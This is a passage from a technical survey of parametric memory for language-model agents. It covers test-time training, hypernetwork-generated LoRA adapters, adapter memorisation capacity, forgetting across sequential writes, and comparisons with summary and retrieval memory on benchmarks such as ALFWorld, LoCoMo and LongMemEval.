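A toy case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agent is holding a bar of soap and has a 50 percent chance of putting it down and a 50 percent chance of going to the bin. It puts the soap down and trains on that choice. If training acts directly on the scores of the two options with a learning rate of 1, the probability of putting the soap down rises to 73 percent. Two more rounds of making the same choice and training on it raise the probability to 82 and then 87 percent.

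The adapter influences its own training text most directly when the agent trains on its own messages. When the agent trains on observations or progress notes, the adapter can influence the text only through the agent's actions, because the base model writes the notes without the adapter. TMEM is closer to training on the agent's own messages, since the adapted model writes the next set of question-answer pairs.

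### Giving less weight to repeated text

Wang and colleagues detect the stuck state by measuring how much an update text repeats earlier ones. They take the set of words $W(x_k)$ in the current text and compare it with the set for each earlier text in the episode:

$$\rho(x_k) = \max_{x'} \frac{|W(x_k) \cap W(x')|}{|W(x_k) \cup W(x')|}$$

The fraction $\rho$ is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "take soapbar 4 from countertop 1" and "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1" share five words out of six, so $\rho$ is 0.83. In failed episodes, $\rho$ rises early and stays high.

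The simplest remedy is to skip any update whose repetition exceeds 0.5. In the example, this would also throw away the "4", the only new piece of information. aTTT instead keeps the update and reduces the influence of the repeated parts. For each token, it looks at the three-token phrases that contain it and counts how often each has occurred in earlier update texts. With $f$ as the highest of these counts, the token's loss gets the weight

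$$w = \max\left(w_{\min},\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right)$$

where $w_{\min}$ is 0.05. A token in a phrase that has already occurred three times gets a weight of 1/4, or 0.25. The floor only comes into play after 19 occurrences.

Suppose the earlier texts contain "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1" three times, and each word counts as one token. In "take soapbar 4 from countertop 1", the only three-token sequence that has occurred before is "from countertop 1". Each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.25, while the other three tokens keep their full weight of 1.

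The weighting slows the loop but can't reverse it, because every weight is positive and training on a failed action still makes that action more likely. In the toy case with two options, the second repetition would count half and the third a third, so the probability of putting the soap down would rise from 73 percent to 78 and then 80, instead of to 82 and then 87.

### What aTTT gained

The table gives the success rates on ALFWorld in percent, averaged over three runs. "Unfiltered" means that every token has full weight.

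| Update text | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 22.4 | 50.7 |
| Own messages, unfiltered | 2.1 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
| Own messages, aTTT | 3.6 | 24.3 | 55.7 |
| Observations, unfiltered | 4.3 | 21.7 | 51.0 |
| Observations, aTTT | 4.5 | 25.0 | 55.5 |
| Progress notes, unfiltered | 4.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| Progress notes, aTTT | 4.8 | 26.7 | 54.3 |

The largest gain, from 50.7 to 55.7 percent, amounts to seven more games out of 140. Unfiltered training has uneven effects and leaves Gemma slightly worse off with two of the three kinds of text, though never by more than 0.7 points, so the loop harms success rates less than one might expect from its mechanism. The weighting improves on unfiltered training in all nine comparisons. For Qwen3.5-9B with its own messages, the difference is 2.6 points, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.4. Most of the differences are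 similarly small relative to the variation between runs, so their consistency is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

The loop shows up more clearly in the model's output probabilities, which unfiltered training moves far from the base model's in failed episodes. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ, rises above 2.0 without the filter and stays below 0.5 with it. Updating too often also removes the benefit. Even the weighted version scores only 51.0 percent when it updates at every step.

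It is less clear why the method gets agents unstuck. In the example with the two bars of soap, an agent on the default schedule has updated only once, after step 5, by the time it heads for the bin. There were no earlier update texts, so every token had full weight and unfiltered training would have made the same change. Perhaps this update stored something useful about the task, but any small change to the weights might have changed a close decision. Wang and colleagues found that the changed actions cluster where the base model was nearly undecided, which fits both explanations. A run with random weight changes of the same size would help distinguish them, but the paper doesn't report one.

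On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, the team used progress notes as the update text. Over 150 issues, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 35.6 to 38.4 percent and Qwen3.5-27B's from 57.8 to 62.7 percent. The paper reports no unfiltered result here, so it's unclear whether the weighting contributed. The larger model had gained nothing on ALFWorld, but its update texts on SWE-bench Lite were about six times as repetitive as they were there. This supports the team's view that aTTT helps agents that could solve a task but lose their way. It does little for an agent that lacks the ability. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, solves 2 percent of ALFWorld's household tasks, and in 30 percent of its steps it writes commands that the game can't parse.

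This training makes a run of 140 household tasks take 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6, or 1.9 times as long. The run handled 16 episodes at once and used separate processors to compute the updates, so total computation may grow by a larger factor than the elapsed time.

The team also tested whether the notes had to be trained into the weights. With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, they put the same kind of progress notes in the system message instead. The agent then succeeded in 49.3 percent of the games, compared with 50.7 percent without notes and 54.3 percent with the notes trained in. (The figure without notes is 51.4 percent in an appendix, with no explanation for the difference.) They think notes in the system message compete with a growing history for the model's attention, and recent observations crowd them out in episodes of more than 30 steps.

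This control is useful but narrow. The agent could still read its full history, so the notes added little information to the prompt. Summary memory usually replaces the history, and this experiment doesn't compare weight updates with that kind of memory.

### A network that outputs the adapter

Gradient steps take time, and somebody has to choose the text for them. Context distillation offers one way to choose. A model answers questions about a document $c$ while reading it, and a copy of the same model learns to give the same answers without the document. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, training reduces

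$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $\theta_c$ are the copy's weights. To store the document rather than one answer, this needs many questions, and the whole process has to start again for the next document.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2026) does most of this computation once, in advance. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a document $c$ into a LoRA adapter $H_\phi(c)$. Training uses the same loss, with $\theta + H_\phi(c)$ in place of $\theta_c$, over about 3.2 million texts. For most of these texts, a larger model wrote ten questions. Gemma-2-2B, the model that receives the adapters, answered them with the text in its context, and its answer probabilities became the target.

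To produce an adapter, the frozen Gemma model first reads the document. At each layer, the hypernetwork condenses the activations of all the tokens into eight vectors. Each vector then becomes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives an adapter of rank 8. For a long document, the hypernetwork processes one chunk at a time and stacks the results. In terms of the correction to the weights, stacking is the same as adding up the chunks' adapters:

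$$BA = \sum_k B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$$

On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, Gemma with a generated adapter reaches 82.5 percent of the score it gets with the passage in its context. On a sample of 100 passages, it reaches 86.6 percent, and generating each adapter takes less than a tenth of a second. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions reaches 65.0 percent and takes more than ten minutes per passage. Distillation that trains on the test question itself reaches 98.8 percent in about nine seconds. The hypernetwork isn't given that question, so its test is harder than TMEM's, in which the model is given the final question when it writes its pairs.

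Results on longer documents are mixed. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the adapters keep about 85 percent of the score the model gets with the document in view, but on MultiFieldQA and QASPER they keep only about half. On MultiFieldQA, ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions does slightly better.

The team also hid a four-digit "magic number" in distracting text of up to 128,000 tokens. Recall was close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although Gemma-2-2B itself can read only 8,000 and the training texts had at most 256. But the hypernetwork for this test had trained only on this one question, in the same words, so it only had to learn to find a number in a fixed sentence and ignore the surrounding text.

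A generated adapter can also make a model worse at answering questions unrelated to the adapter's source text. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The unmodified model scored 20.1 percent on word overlap, mostly from what it already knew, and the adapter cut this to 9.6 percent. Ordinary distillation on the same sentence did not lower the score (21.1 percent). The team thinks the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document because all its training questions were. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

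Later papers extend the idea. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the whole adapter jointly, whereas *Doc-to-LoRA* generates each layer's part independently. *Internalizer* (2026) applies a hypernetwork to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicts the next token correctly 84.9 percent of the time when given the true preceding text, about 22 points more than without the adapter. The base model therefore gets about 63 percent right using only the preceding text and its knowledge of the language, and the adapter corrects a little more than half of the remaining errors. The adapted model's accuracy on real tasks has not yet been measured.

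In *vSFT* (2026), the input is feedback rather than a document. A supervisor tells the agent in words what to do differently, and a hypernetwork turns the comment into a weight update. The paper mentions that with this family of methods, the text can serve as the master copy. A person can read and edit it, and the software generates the adapter from it when needed. Removing one fact then means editing the text and generating a new adapter, which avoids part of the problem with deletion, but only as long as somebody keeps the text.

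### Carrying the adapter from one session to the next

*Doc-to-LoRA* turns each document into a separate adapter and has no rule for updating an old one. An assistant that talks to the same person for months needs such a rule, because adding up the adapters from all sessions makes the memory larger with each session and leaves contradictions in place. *RPMem*, by researchers at Fudan University and Alibaba, learns a rule for updating the existing memory.

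It has two parts, which the researchers train separately. The first is a compiler much like the Sakana hypernetwork. It turns session $t$ into a block of numbers $q_t$, whose size doesn't depend on the session's length, and a decoder turns such a block into a LoRA adapter. The compiler, too, learns by context distillation. The second part is a gate that merges the new block with the accumulated memory $h_{t-1}$:

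$$z_t = \sigma\left([h_{t-1};\, q_t]\,W_g + b_g\right), \qquad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \odot q_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. If $z$ is 0.9 for some number in the memory, that number keeps 90 percent of its old value and takes 10 percent from the new session. After ten sessions at this rate, about 35 percent of the original contribution is left. The gate sets $z$ separately for each number, so it can overwrite one part of the memory and preserve another.

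The gate learns from questions with known answers. PERMA tests whether a model keeps track of a user's preferences over many sessions. The researchers trained the gate on nine PERMA users and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. With Qwen3-8B, the system answered 85.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with the full history in its context and 80.2 percent for Metis-9B, a model with a built-in updatable memory.

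*RPMem* beats the full history even though its compiler only learns to imitate a model that is reading the text. This may be partly because it reads one session at a time, which is easier than reading all of them at once. The gate also makes a large difference, and it is trained on answers from the benchmark. When the researchers replaced it with a simple average of the sessions' adapters, accuracy fell to 54.2 percent, and stacking the adapters gave 13.8 percent. Training on the benchmark isn't enough by itself, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only about 60 percent, but it does make the comparison with untrained text memories uneven.

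A gate also works less well away from its training data. On a second benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, a gate trained on PERMA scored 38.1 percent, compared with 45.7 for a gate trained on PersonaMem-v2 and 35.3 for plain averaging. (The main result on this benchmark is 40.2 percent, so the two tests must differ.) A third benchmark, PrefEval, has questions about a preference that the user stated 10, 70 or 300 turns earlier. After 10 turns, the text-based system LightMem scores 81.3 percent and *RPMem* 69.8. After 300 turns, *RPMem* is slightly ahead, with 74.8 percent to 73.5. *RPMem*'s accuracy rises as the preference gets older, which is odd for a memory and may have more to do with the gate's training than with better retention.

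Reading and writing the memory are fast. After 64 sessions, adding another takes 0.043 seconds, compared with 12.6 seconds for the text-based Mem0. With histories of about 32,000 tokens, the model takes 0.055 seconds of computation per question, compared with 4.3 seconds when it reads the full text. But the memory takes up 36.6 megabytes per user, about 265 times as much as the plain text of the 64 sessions. Training the compiler took an estimated 338 GPU-hours.

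The adapter also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, drops from 75.2 to 73.8 percent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it drops from 81.7 to 77.9.

The compiler always reads a session with frozen weights, so the accumulated memory can't distort how the system encodes the next session. But the memory can still affect what the assistant says in that session, and those words go into the next block, which creates a different form of the self-training loop. Benchmarks with prewritten histories can't reveal this effect because the assistant's earlier replies are fixed.

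### Training on whatever comes in

The remaining methods train on the incoming text itself, without first selecting what is worth remembering. They differ mainly in how long the weight changes last.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter on users' questions without answers. Their method, TLM, lowers the questions' perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. TLM skips questions with a perplexity below about 20 and, among the rest, gives more weight to those with higher perplexity.

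For a small learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step on a question $x$ changes the log-probability of its correct answer $y$ by approximately

$$\eta\, \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log p(x),\ \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues tested a Llama model on 400 batches of questions and answers and found that the inner product was positive in 98.75 percent of them. So learning to predict the questions usually helps with the answers, even though the questions don't contain them.

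With Llama3-8B, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 24.5 to 32.1 percent on geography questions and from 12.7 to 23.7 percent on medicine. The paper claims an improvement of at least 20 percent in such specialist fields, but in its own results Llama2-13B improved by only about 16 percent on finance. Some of the gain may come from style, since an answer in the right vocabulary overlaps more with the reference. Style should matter less on GSM8K, where only an exact answer counts. Two of the four models gained about half a point on it, one gained 4.6 points, and the smallest model gained 13.4.

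These figures come from a setting where the model can train on the test questions before the final scoring. When it had to answer questions as they arrived and updated after every 100, its score on medicine rose only from 12.7 to 13.4 percent. The procedure never resets the adapter, which accumulates changes from every question, so one user's wording can affect the next user's answer. TMEM, by contrast, stores particular facts about one task and discards them afterwards.

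Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update the model while it reads a single long text. They use no adapter. In each feed-forward block they change the last matrix, $W$, after every chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, \hat{V}^\top Z$$

$Z$ contains the activations that each token in the chunk produced, and $\hat{V}$ contains a target for each token, built from the tokens that follow it. Their product links each token's activations to its target. If the text contains "the client refuses Friday", the activations at "refuses" become associated with "Friday", and "Friday" becomes more likely the next time similar activations occur. This takes a single matrix multiplication, with no backward pass through the layers to compute a gradient. The model does need some additional training beforehand to learn good targets.

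According to a theorem in the paper, such an update raises the score of the right word and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. The theorem assumes that contributions from unrelated parts of the text cancel out on average, so it leaves out much of the overlap problem in the weekday toy model.

The rule stores associations from the whole text, whether or not they will matter, and each new text starts from the original matrix. The model can still attend to the text, so the weights aren't its only memory. With this rule added, Qwen3-4B did better on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) is similar, but its target is the model's own internal state at the next position, and it updates the weights before the model starts its answer. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the question, which restores some of the selection that TMEM leaves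 to the model.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* relies much more heavily on the weights. Its attention layers cover only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything older is retained only in the weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on next-token prediction, which updates feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has an extra layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release. The weights reset for each new text. When the model writes more than 1,000 tokens, it trains on those too, so a long answer creates the same loop as in aTTT, but without a filter for repetition.

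With three billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, this model predicts text slightly better than one with full attention and runs 2.7 times as fast, but it can't recall details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99 percent of the time, and the model with weight updates found it 6 percent of the time. A model with the same short attention window and no updates found it 7 percent of the time, so the updates stored nothing useful for this task. The Sakana hypernetwork could recall its magic number from far outside Gemma's context window because its training rewarded that kind of recall. Training a model to predict the next word of a book rewards it for tracking topic and style, and a random number in the middle contributes almost nothing to the loss.

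## How much can a LoRA adapter remember, and what does it lose?

Weights can store a random number if training rewards the model for recalling it. How much else they can store depends partly on what counts as remembering. Take the client who refuses Friday meetings. An agent that has read the email might need any of these:

- word-for-word recall, to quote the email
- the fact in new wording, to answer "Would the 14th suit them?" when the 14th is a Friday
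- a conclusion from several facts, to work out that the meeting must be on Thursday because the room is free only on Thursdays and Fridays
- a changed habit of action, so that it checks any client's restrictions before it proposes a date

Most capacity experiments measure word-for-word recall, which is the easiest to score.

### Room for random text

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters' capacity in bits. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a fixed set of 2,048. Each pick takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't help to predict them. If the adapted model's probabilities would let a compression program store a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must hold the other 604. They added sequences until the total number of bits held in the adapter stopped growing.

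LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for training all the weights of the same small model. Adapters on feed-forward matrices held 51 percent more than adapters of the same size on attention matrices. An adapter on a model with random weights held about as much as one on a pretrained model, once training could also rescale the output. A large capacity in bits therefore doesn't mean that the model can use what it stores.

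By this measure, TMEM's adapter has plenty of room. At 2 bits each, its trained weights could hold about a million bits. An average LoCoMo history of 24,000 tokens would need 264,000 bits at 11 bits per token, and ordinary conversation needs far fewer because it is easier to predict. TMEM freezes $A$, whereas Tan and colleagues trained it, so the adapter's real capacity may be lower. TMEM also lacks training time, taking only about thirty steps for a whole conversation. On their smallest model, Tan's team trained for up to 256,000 steps, and the capacity they measured after 16,000 steps was still 14 to 34 percent lower than after the longest training.

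### From lower loss to exact recall

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked for a formula that relates an adapter's size to what it memorises. They trained adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with long passages, in which they replaced between none and all of the tokens with random ones, and with lists of phone numbers. Their "Parametric Memory Law" is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(r, \ell) = C\, r^{\alpha}\, \ell^{-\beta} + b$$

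Here $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ is the reduction in average loss per token, $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\ell$ is the number of tokens to memorise. The constants $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to the experiments, with $R^2$ above 0.98 in every setting.

The paper doesn't report the fitted constants, so readers can't use the formula to calculate the rank a given text needs. The formula still shows how rank trades off against text length. With the invented values $b = 0$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.6$, doubling the text length multiplies the loss reduction by $2^{-0.6}$, or about 0.66. To make up for this, the rank has to grow by a factor of $2^{\beta/\alpha} = 4$.

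The law predicts loss, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee exact recall. A model that always outputs its most probable token is certain to output the right one if that token's probability is above one half, which corresponds to a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. To guarantee that the whole text is correct, every token must meet this condition. In a text of 100 tokens where 99 have a probability of 99 percent and one has 30 percent, the average loss is only 0.022, but the model may well get the 30 percent token wrong, and the error then becomes part of the context for every later token. In the experiments, the position of the first token with a probability below one half closely tracked the position of the first error (a rank correlation of 0.908).

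Xu and colleagues call this threshold a "deterministic phase transition", but it only reflects the fact that two tokens can't both have more than half of the probability. A token with 40 percent can also be the most likely one if every other token has less. A more serious limitation is that the fit excludes runs whose final loss was 0.69 or lower, so the law describes adapters that haven't yet learned their text.

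The threshold did lead to a useful training method. Its simplest version trains only on tokens whose loss is still above 0.693. With a rank-256 adapter and purely random text, Qwen3-8B reproduced 47.7 percent of the tokens after ordinary training and 100 percent after the selective kind. The adapter was the same size in both cases, so ordinary training had left much of its capacity unused. (The paper says that both versions of the method consistently beat ordinary training. On Llama at rank 16, however, the more elaborate version reached 81.1 percent and ordinary training 94.7.)

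### When an adapter looks full

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) tested adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of material. One data set pairs invented names with phone numbers. The other, CounterFact, contains statements that contradict what the model knows, such as "Paris is in Italy". Recall rose with rank, but with diminishing returns. At a fixed rank, recall held steady until the text reached a certain length, then fell sharply. Adapters of lower rank reached that point with less text.

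In one experiment, a rank-32 adapter couldn't learn a phone book of 64,000 tokens. The team interprets this as the adapter reaching its capacity, but a rough calculation points to another cause. A rank-32 adapter on all matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million trained weights, which could hold about 170 million bits even at Tan's lowest figure. The phone book has about 2,300 entries at roughly 28 tokens each, and each random ten-digit number carries 33 bits, so the numbers total about 76,000 bits. The adapter had room for around two thousand times as much.

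It had far less time to learn them. The team trained these adapters for 1,500 steps of eight examples each, or 12,000 examples in total, so each phone number appeared about five times. Xu's team trained until the loss levelled off. Their rank-64 adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-8B, with about three million trained weights, reproduced every number in lists of up to 3,200. Recall probably falls sharply at the point where 1,500 steps are no longer enough, and a higher rank may help partly because it speeds up learning.

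The same problem affects the study's advice on efficiency. Back's team measured efficiency as the most text an adapter could handle divided by its number of trained weights, and found it was highest at around rank 4. Tan's team found the opposite trend, with total storage growing as about $r^{1.13}$ between ranks 1 and 16, slightly faster than the number of weights. Back's tests stopped at 20,000 tokens, so any adapter that could handle that much was scored as holding 20,000. Doubling such an adapter's rank halves its measured efficiency, even if it could hold far more.

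### Using a fact rather than repeating it

Back and colleagues ran a test closer to real use. They took the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had a language model write 30 questions about each, covering single facts, relations between ideas and the logic of the whole argument. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The introduction itself | 3.19 | 4.59 |
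| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| 8 summaries and 40 pairs | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Original, summaries, rewrites and pairs | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Question-answer pairs did best among the single formats, as they did for TMEM, and here the model that wrote them couldn't see the test questions. But forty pairs cover an introduction of about 950 tokens so densely that many test questions must closely resemble a training pair. GPT-4.1 wrote these pairs. Pairs that the smaller models wrote themselves gave worse results, which is a problem for an agent that has to write its own update text.

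These scores combine recall and inference. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", and asked several kinds of question about each. A paraphrase question asks what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C. A composition question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading requires the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the fact.

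When the training text repeated one sentence in two formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. The models could recite the fact but often couldn't apply it. With 24 varied examples (rewordings, questions and answers, consequences), the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Training longer on the repeated sentence didn't consistently help, but 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or a paraphrase cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Variety seems to matter more here than worked examples of the conclusion.

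The composition questions combine one new fact with something the model already knew, like the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Combining several facts from the adapter is harder to test. The closest test is Back's experiment with NarrativeQA, whose questions draw on distant parts of a long story. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single adapter for the whole story raised overlap with the reference answers from 13.1 to 27.1 percent, compared with 33.8 percent when the model could read the story.

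None of these experiments measures whether an agent's habits of action change. Xu's team came closest by training an adapter on 500 solved examples of $3x + 5y + 7$. At rank 16, an adapter trained in the ordinary way scored 100 percent on the training examples and 41 percent on new ones, so it had memorised the examples without fully learning the rule. A result from Tan's team suggests that a skill needs less storage than the examples that teach it. On three-digit addition, an adapter trained by reinforcement learning matched the accuracy of one trained on worked answers while storing about a third as much information about the particular examples. Finding out whether an agent acts differently after a memory write requires tests like the household tasks in the aTTT study.

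### One adapter or many?

If a single adapter can't learn everything, an agent could keep several and load the one it needs. Back's team split the 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters, which together had as many weights as the rank-32 adapter, and used a selector that always loaded the right one. Recall stayed high where the single adapter had failed. But if each small adapter also got 1,500 steps, as the listed settings imply, training covered each number about forty times instead of five. The higher recall may therefore come from the extra training rather than the split.

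A real agent also has to find the right adapter. On the research papers, choosing one by comparing text embeddings of the question and each paper, a standard retrieval method, worked worse than using a single adapter for all 15 papers. Three selectors designed for adapters did no better overall on two long-document tests. So parametric memory has the same search problem as retrieval memory, but a person can't look at the selected adapter and see that it is the wrong one.

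Loading several candidates and merging them offers some protection against a wrong choice, but merging weakens each of them. In the weekday example, averaging the adapter with two others that have no bearing on the question leaves its correction with a third of its strength, and "Friday" reaches only 26 percent instead of 40. Adding the corrections without averaging keeps each at full strength, but their side effects add up as well, and in Back's test this ruined the answers. Averaging the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately creates a further problem. For two adapters it gives

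$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

Each memory has a quarter of its strength, and the last two terms are combinations that nobody trained.

The most robust method in the comparison, TIES, drops the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change the same weight in opposite directions. With three candidates, it roughly matched the single adapter. But when only adapters relevant to the question were merged, one adapter did best and each additional one lowered the score. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose answer depends on facts in several adapters.

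### Why a new memory damages an old one

Giving each new memory its own adapter doesn't protect the old ones while all of them are active. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) writes the effect of a new adapter on an old input as

$$\Delta h(x) = \eta\, B_{\text{new}} A_{\text{new}}\, x$$

where $x$ is the activation that an old question produces and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. Unless this product happens to be zero, the output changes, even though the old adapter is frozen. TMEM is more exposed, because it keeps training the same $B$, and all its memories pass through the same six numbers in each matrix.

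A correction can also leave the old fact in place. Suppose the client in the weekday example now refuses Wednesdays instead of Fridays. After the first update, "Friday" has a probability of 40 percent and every other day has 15. One more gradient step on the same question, with "Wednesday" as the answer and $A$ frozen, raises "Wednesday" to 35 percent and lowers "Friday" to 27, still above its original 20 percent. An agent that always picks the likeliest answer is now right, but one that samples says "Friday" more than a quarter of the time. More training would lower the probability of "Friday" further for this wording, but a differently worded question may share more features with the first update than with the second, and the agent can then still favor the old answer.

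*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives a related result for whole tasks. Before a network has developed specialised features for its first task, a second task interferes most when the two are moderately similar. This is plausible because unrelated tasks barely overlap and nearly identical ones require the same answers. The theory also predicts that restricting which parts of the adapter may change strongly reduces forgetting, and experiments on small image classifiers supported this prediction.

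*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) applies such a restriction to memory in a language model. A selector assigns each write to a few columns of $B$ and freezes the rest, so two memories can interfere only in the columns they share. When a later question asks about a stored fact, the selector has to choose the columns that hold that fact, which is the routing problem on a smaller scale.

### Twenty facts in a row

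Back's team didn't test repeated updating, which their paper lists as a next step, but O'Neill's team did. They wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, each with a new rank-16 adapter that they merged into the model before training the next. After the last merge, they rechecked the first nineteen facts.

With repeated sentences, the model correctly answered 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts under strict grading. It correctly answered 46 percent with varied examples and 13 to 31 percent with context distillation, depending on the version.

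In a second experiment, they wrote one fact and then ten others, and varied the training text for each part separately.

| Training text of the first fact | Ten repetitive writes follow | Ten varied writes follow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the first fact survived depended almost entirely on the later writes. So even if an agent writes an important memory carefully, careless writes afterwards can make it unusable.

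But the old facts hadn't all vanished. When the model could no longer use a fact in any test question, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Repetitive training may make the model answer almost anything in the style of the latest fact, which would hide the older ones rather than erase them. Whatever the cause, a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that a fact is gone, which matters when someone asks for the fact to be deleted.

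O'Neill and colleagues also tested O-LoRA, which penalizes each new $A$ for responding to the same directions as earlier ones. It reduced the overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on application and composition questions barely changed (46.7 percent, compared with 44.4 without the penalty). The overlap was already small, close to the roughly 0.006 expected by the usual measure for two random sets of 16 directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions. The SPACE-LoRA formula suggests another reason the penalty had little effect. Damage depends on whether the new $A$ responds to the activations of old questions, and these activations aren't confined to the directions that the old $A$ responds to.

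*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports forgetting on a larger scale, with four sets of 500 facts written one after another. Recall of the first set fell from 50.9 percent to 33.5, 19.9 and then 15.7 percent as the model learned the other three. The method differs from an ordinary adapter because it confines its updates to a limited space that leaves the model's released file unchanged. Part of the forgetting is specific to this design, because each update used up a constant fraction of the remaining space.

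O'Neill's training was much heavier than TMEM's five small steps per write, so these rates may not apply to TMEM. Lighter training should disturb old memories less, but it also stores new ones less firmly.

### Damage beyond the stored facts

An adapter can also harm abilities unrelated to its contents, as *RPMem*'s did with school maths and following instructions. Back's results on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, show another sign of damage. With the full text in context, Qwen3-8B scored 72.9 percent, but adding an adapter trained on that same text lowered the score to 67.5. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.2 to 64.1, and to 58.7 with a single adapter that a selector had chosen from several. Since the full text was in context each time, the adapter must have made the model worse at using that text. Adapters didn't always lower scores, though. Three merged adapters raised Qwen's score to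 76.3, and on NarrativeQA a single adapter helped Llama slightly and hurt Qwen.

Stored text has none of these side effects on the model while it stays out of the context. The original email remains exact however many entries follow it, and a correction can carry a date that shows which version is newer. In O'Neill's study, the original model with the relevant fact in its prompt answered 91 percent of the questions correctly under lenient grading. That result assumes a perfect search, since the right fact was chosen in advance. Twenty short sentences need no search, because they all fit into the prompt. With a long record the advantage shrinks, and in Back's test the model also did much worse with the 64,000-token phone book in its context.

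*MemVerse* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with memory stored in weights. It keeps the original passages, links them through a graph of people, events and concepts, and periodically trains a small separate model to imitate what retrieval returns. For each question, the system uses a confidence score to choose between the small model and the slower search. If the small model forgets something, the system can retrain it on the stored passage.

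## Does parametric memory beat summaries and retrieval?

Ren and colleagues compared TMEM with agents that keep summaries, agents that retrieve stored text, and agents with no separate memory. TMEM had the best overall score on every test with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Many of the margins are small, though, and the experiments don't show how much of the lead comes from storing experience in weights.

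### What the tests ask

LoCoMo has ten conversations, each between two speakers, and 1,986 questions about them, according to *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026). *TransMem* (2026) counts 841 questions that need one fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 open-domain ones. The other 446 are adversarial. Many studies leave these out, and Ren's team doesn't say whether it did. One question was whether Melanie would prefer a national park or a theme park. The agent had written pairs about her family's camping trips, and it answered "national park".

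LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own long history of chats between a user and an assistant. In one, a user asks how much they earned from selling products at markets. Over several chats they had mentioned $225 for jam, $150 for potted herbs and $120 for fresh herbs, so the agent has to find all three amounts and add them.

Ren's team scored both tests by word overlap (F1) and by exact match, which ignores capitals and punctuation. The reference answer about Melanie is "National park; she likes the outdoors", so the answer "national park" gets an F1 of $2 \times 2/(2+6)$, or 50 percent, and no exact match. The agent answered the market question with "$225 + $150 + $120 = $495", which gets an F1 of 40 percent because the reference is just "$495". Both answers are correct, but their scores depend on how the agent phrased them.

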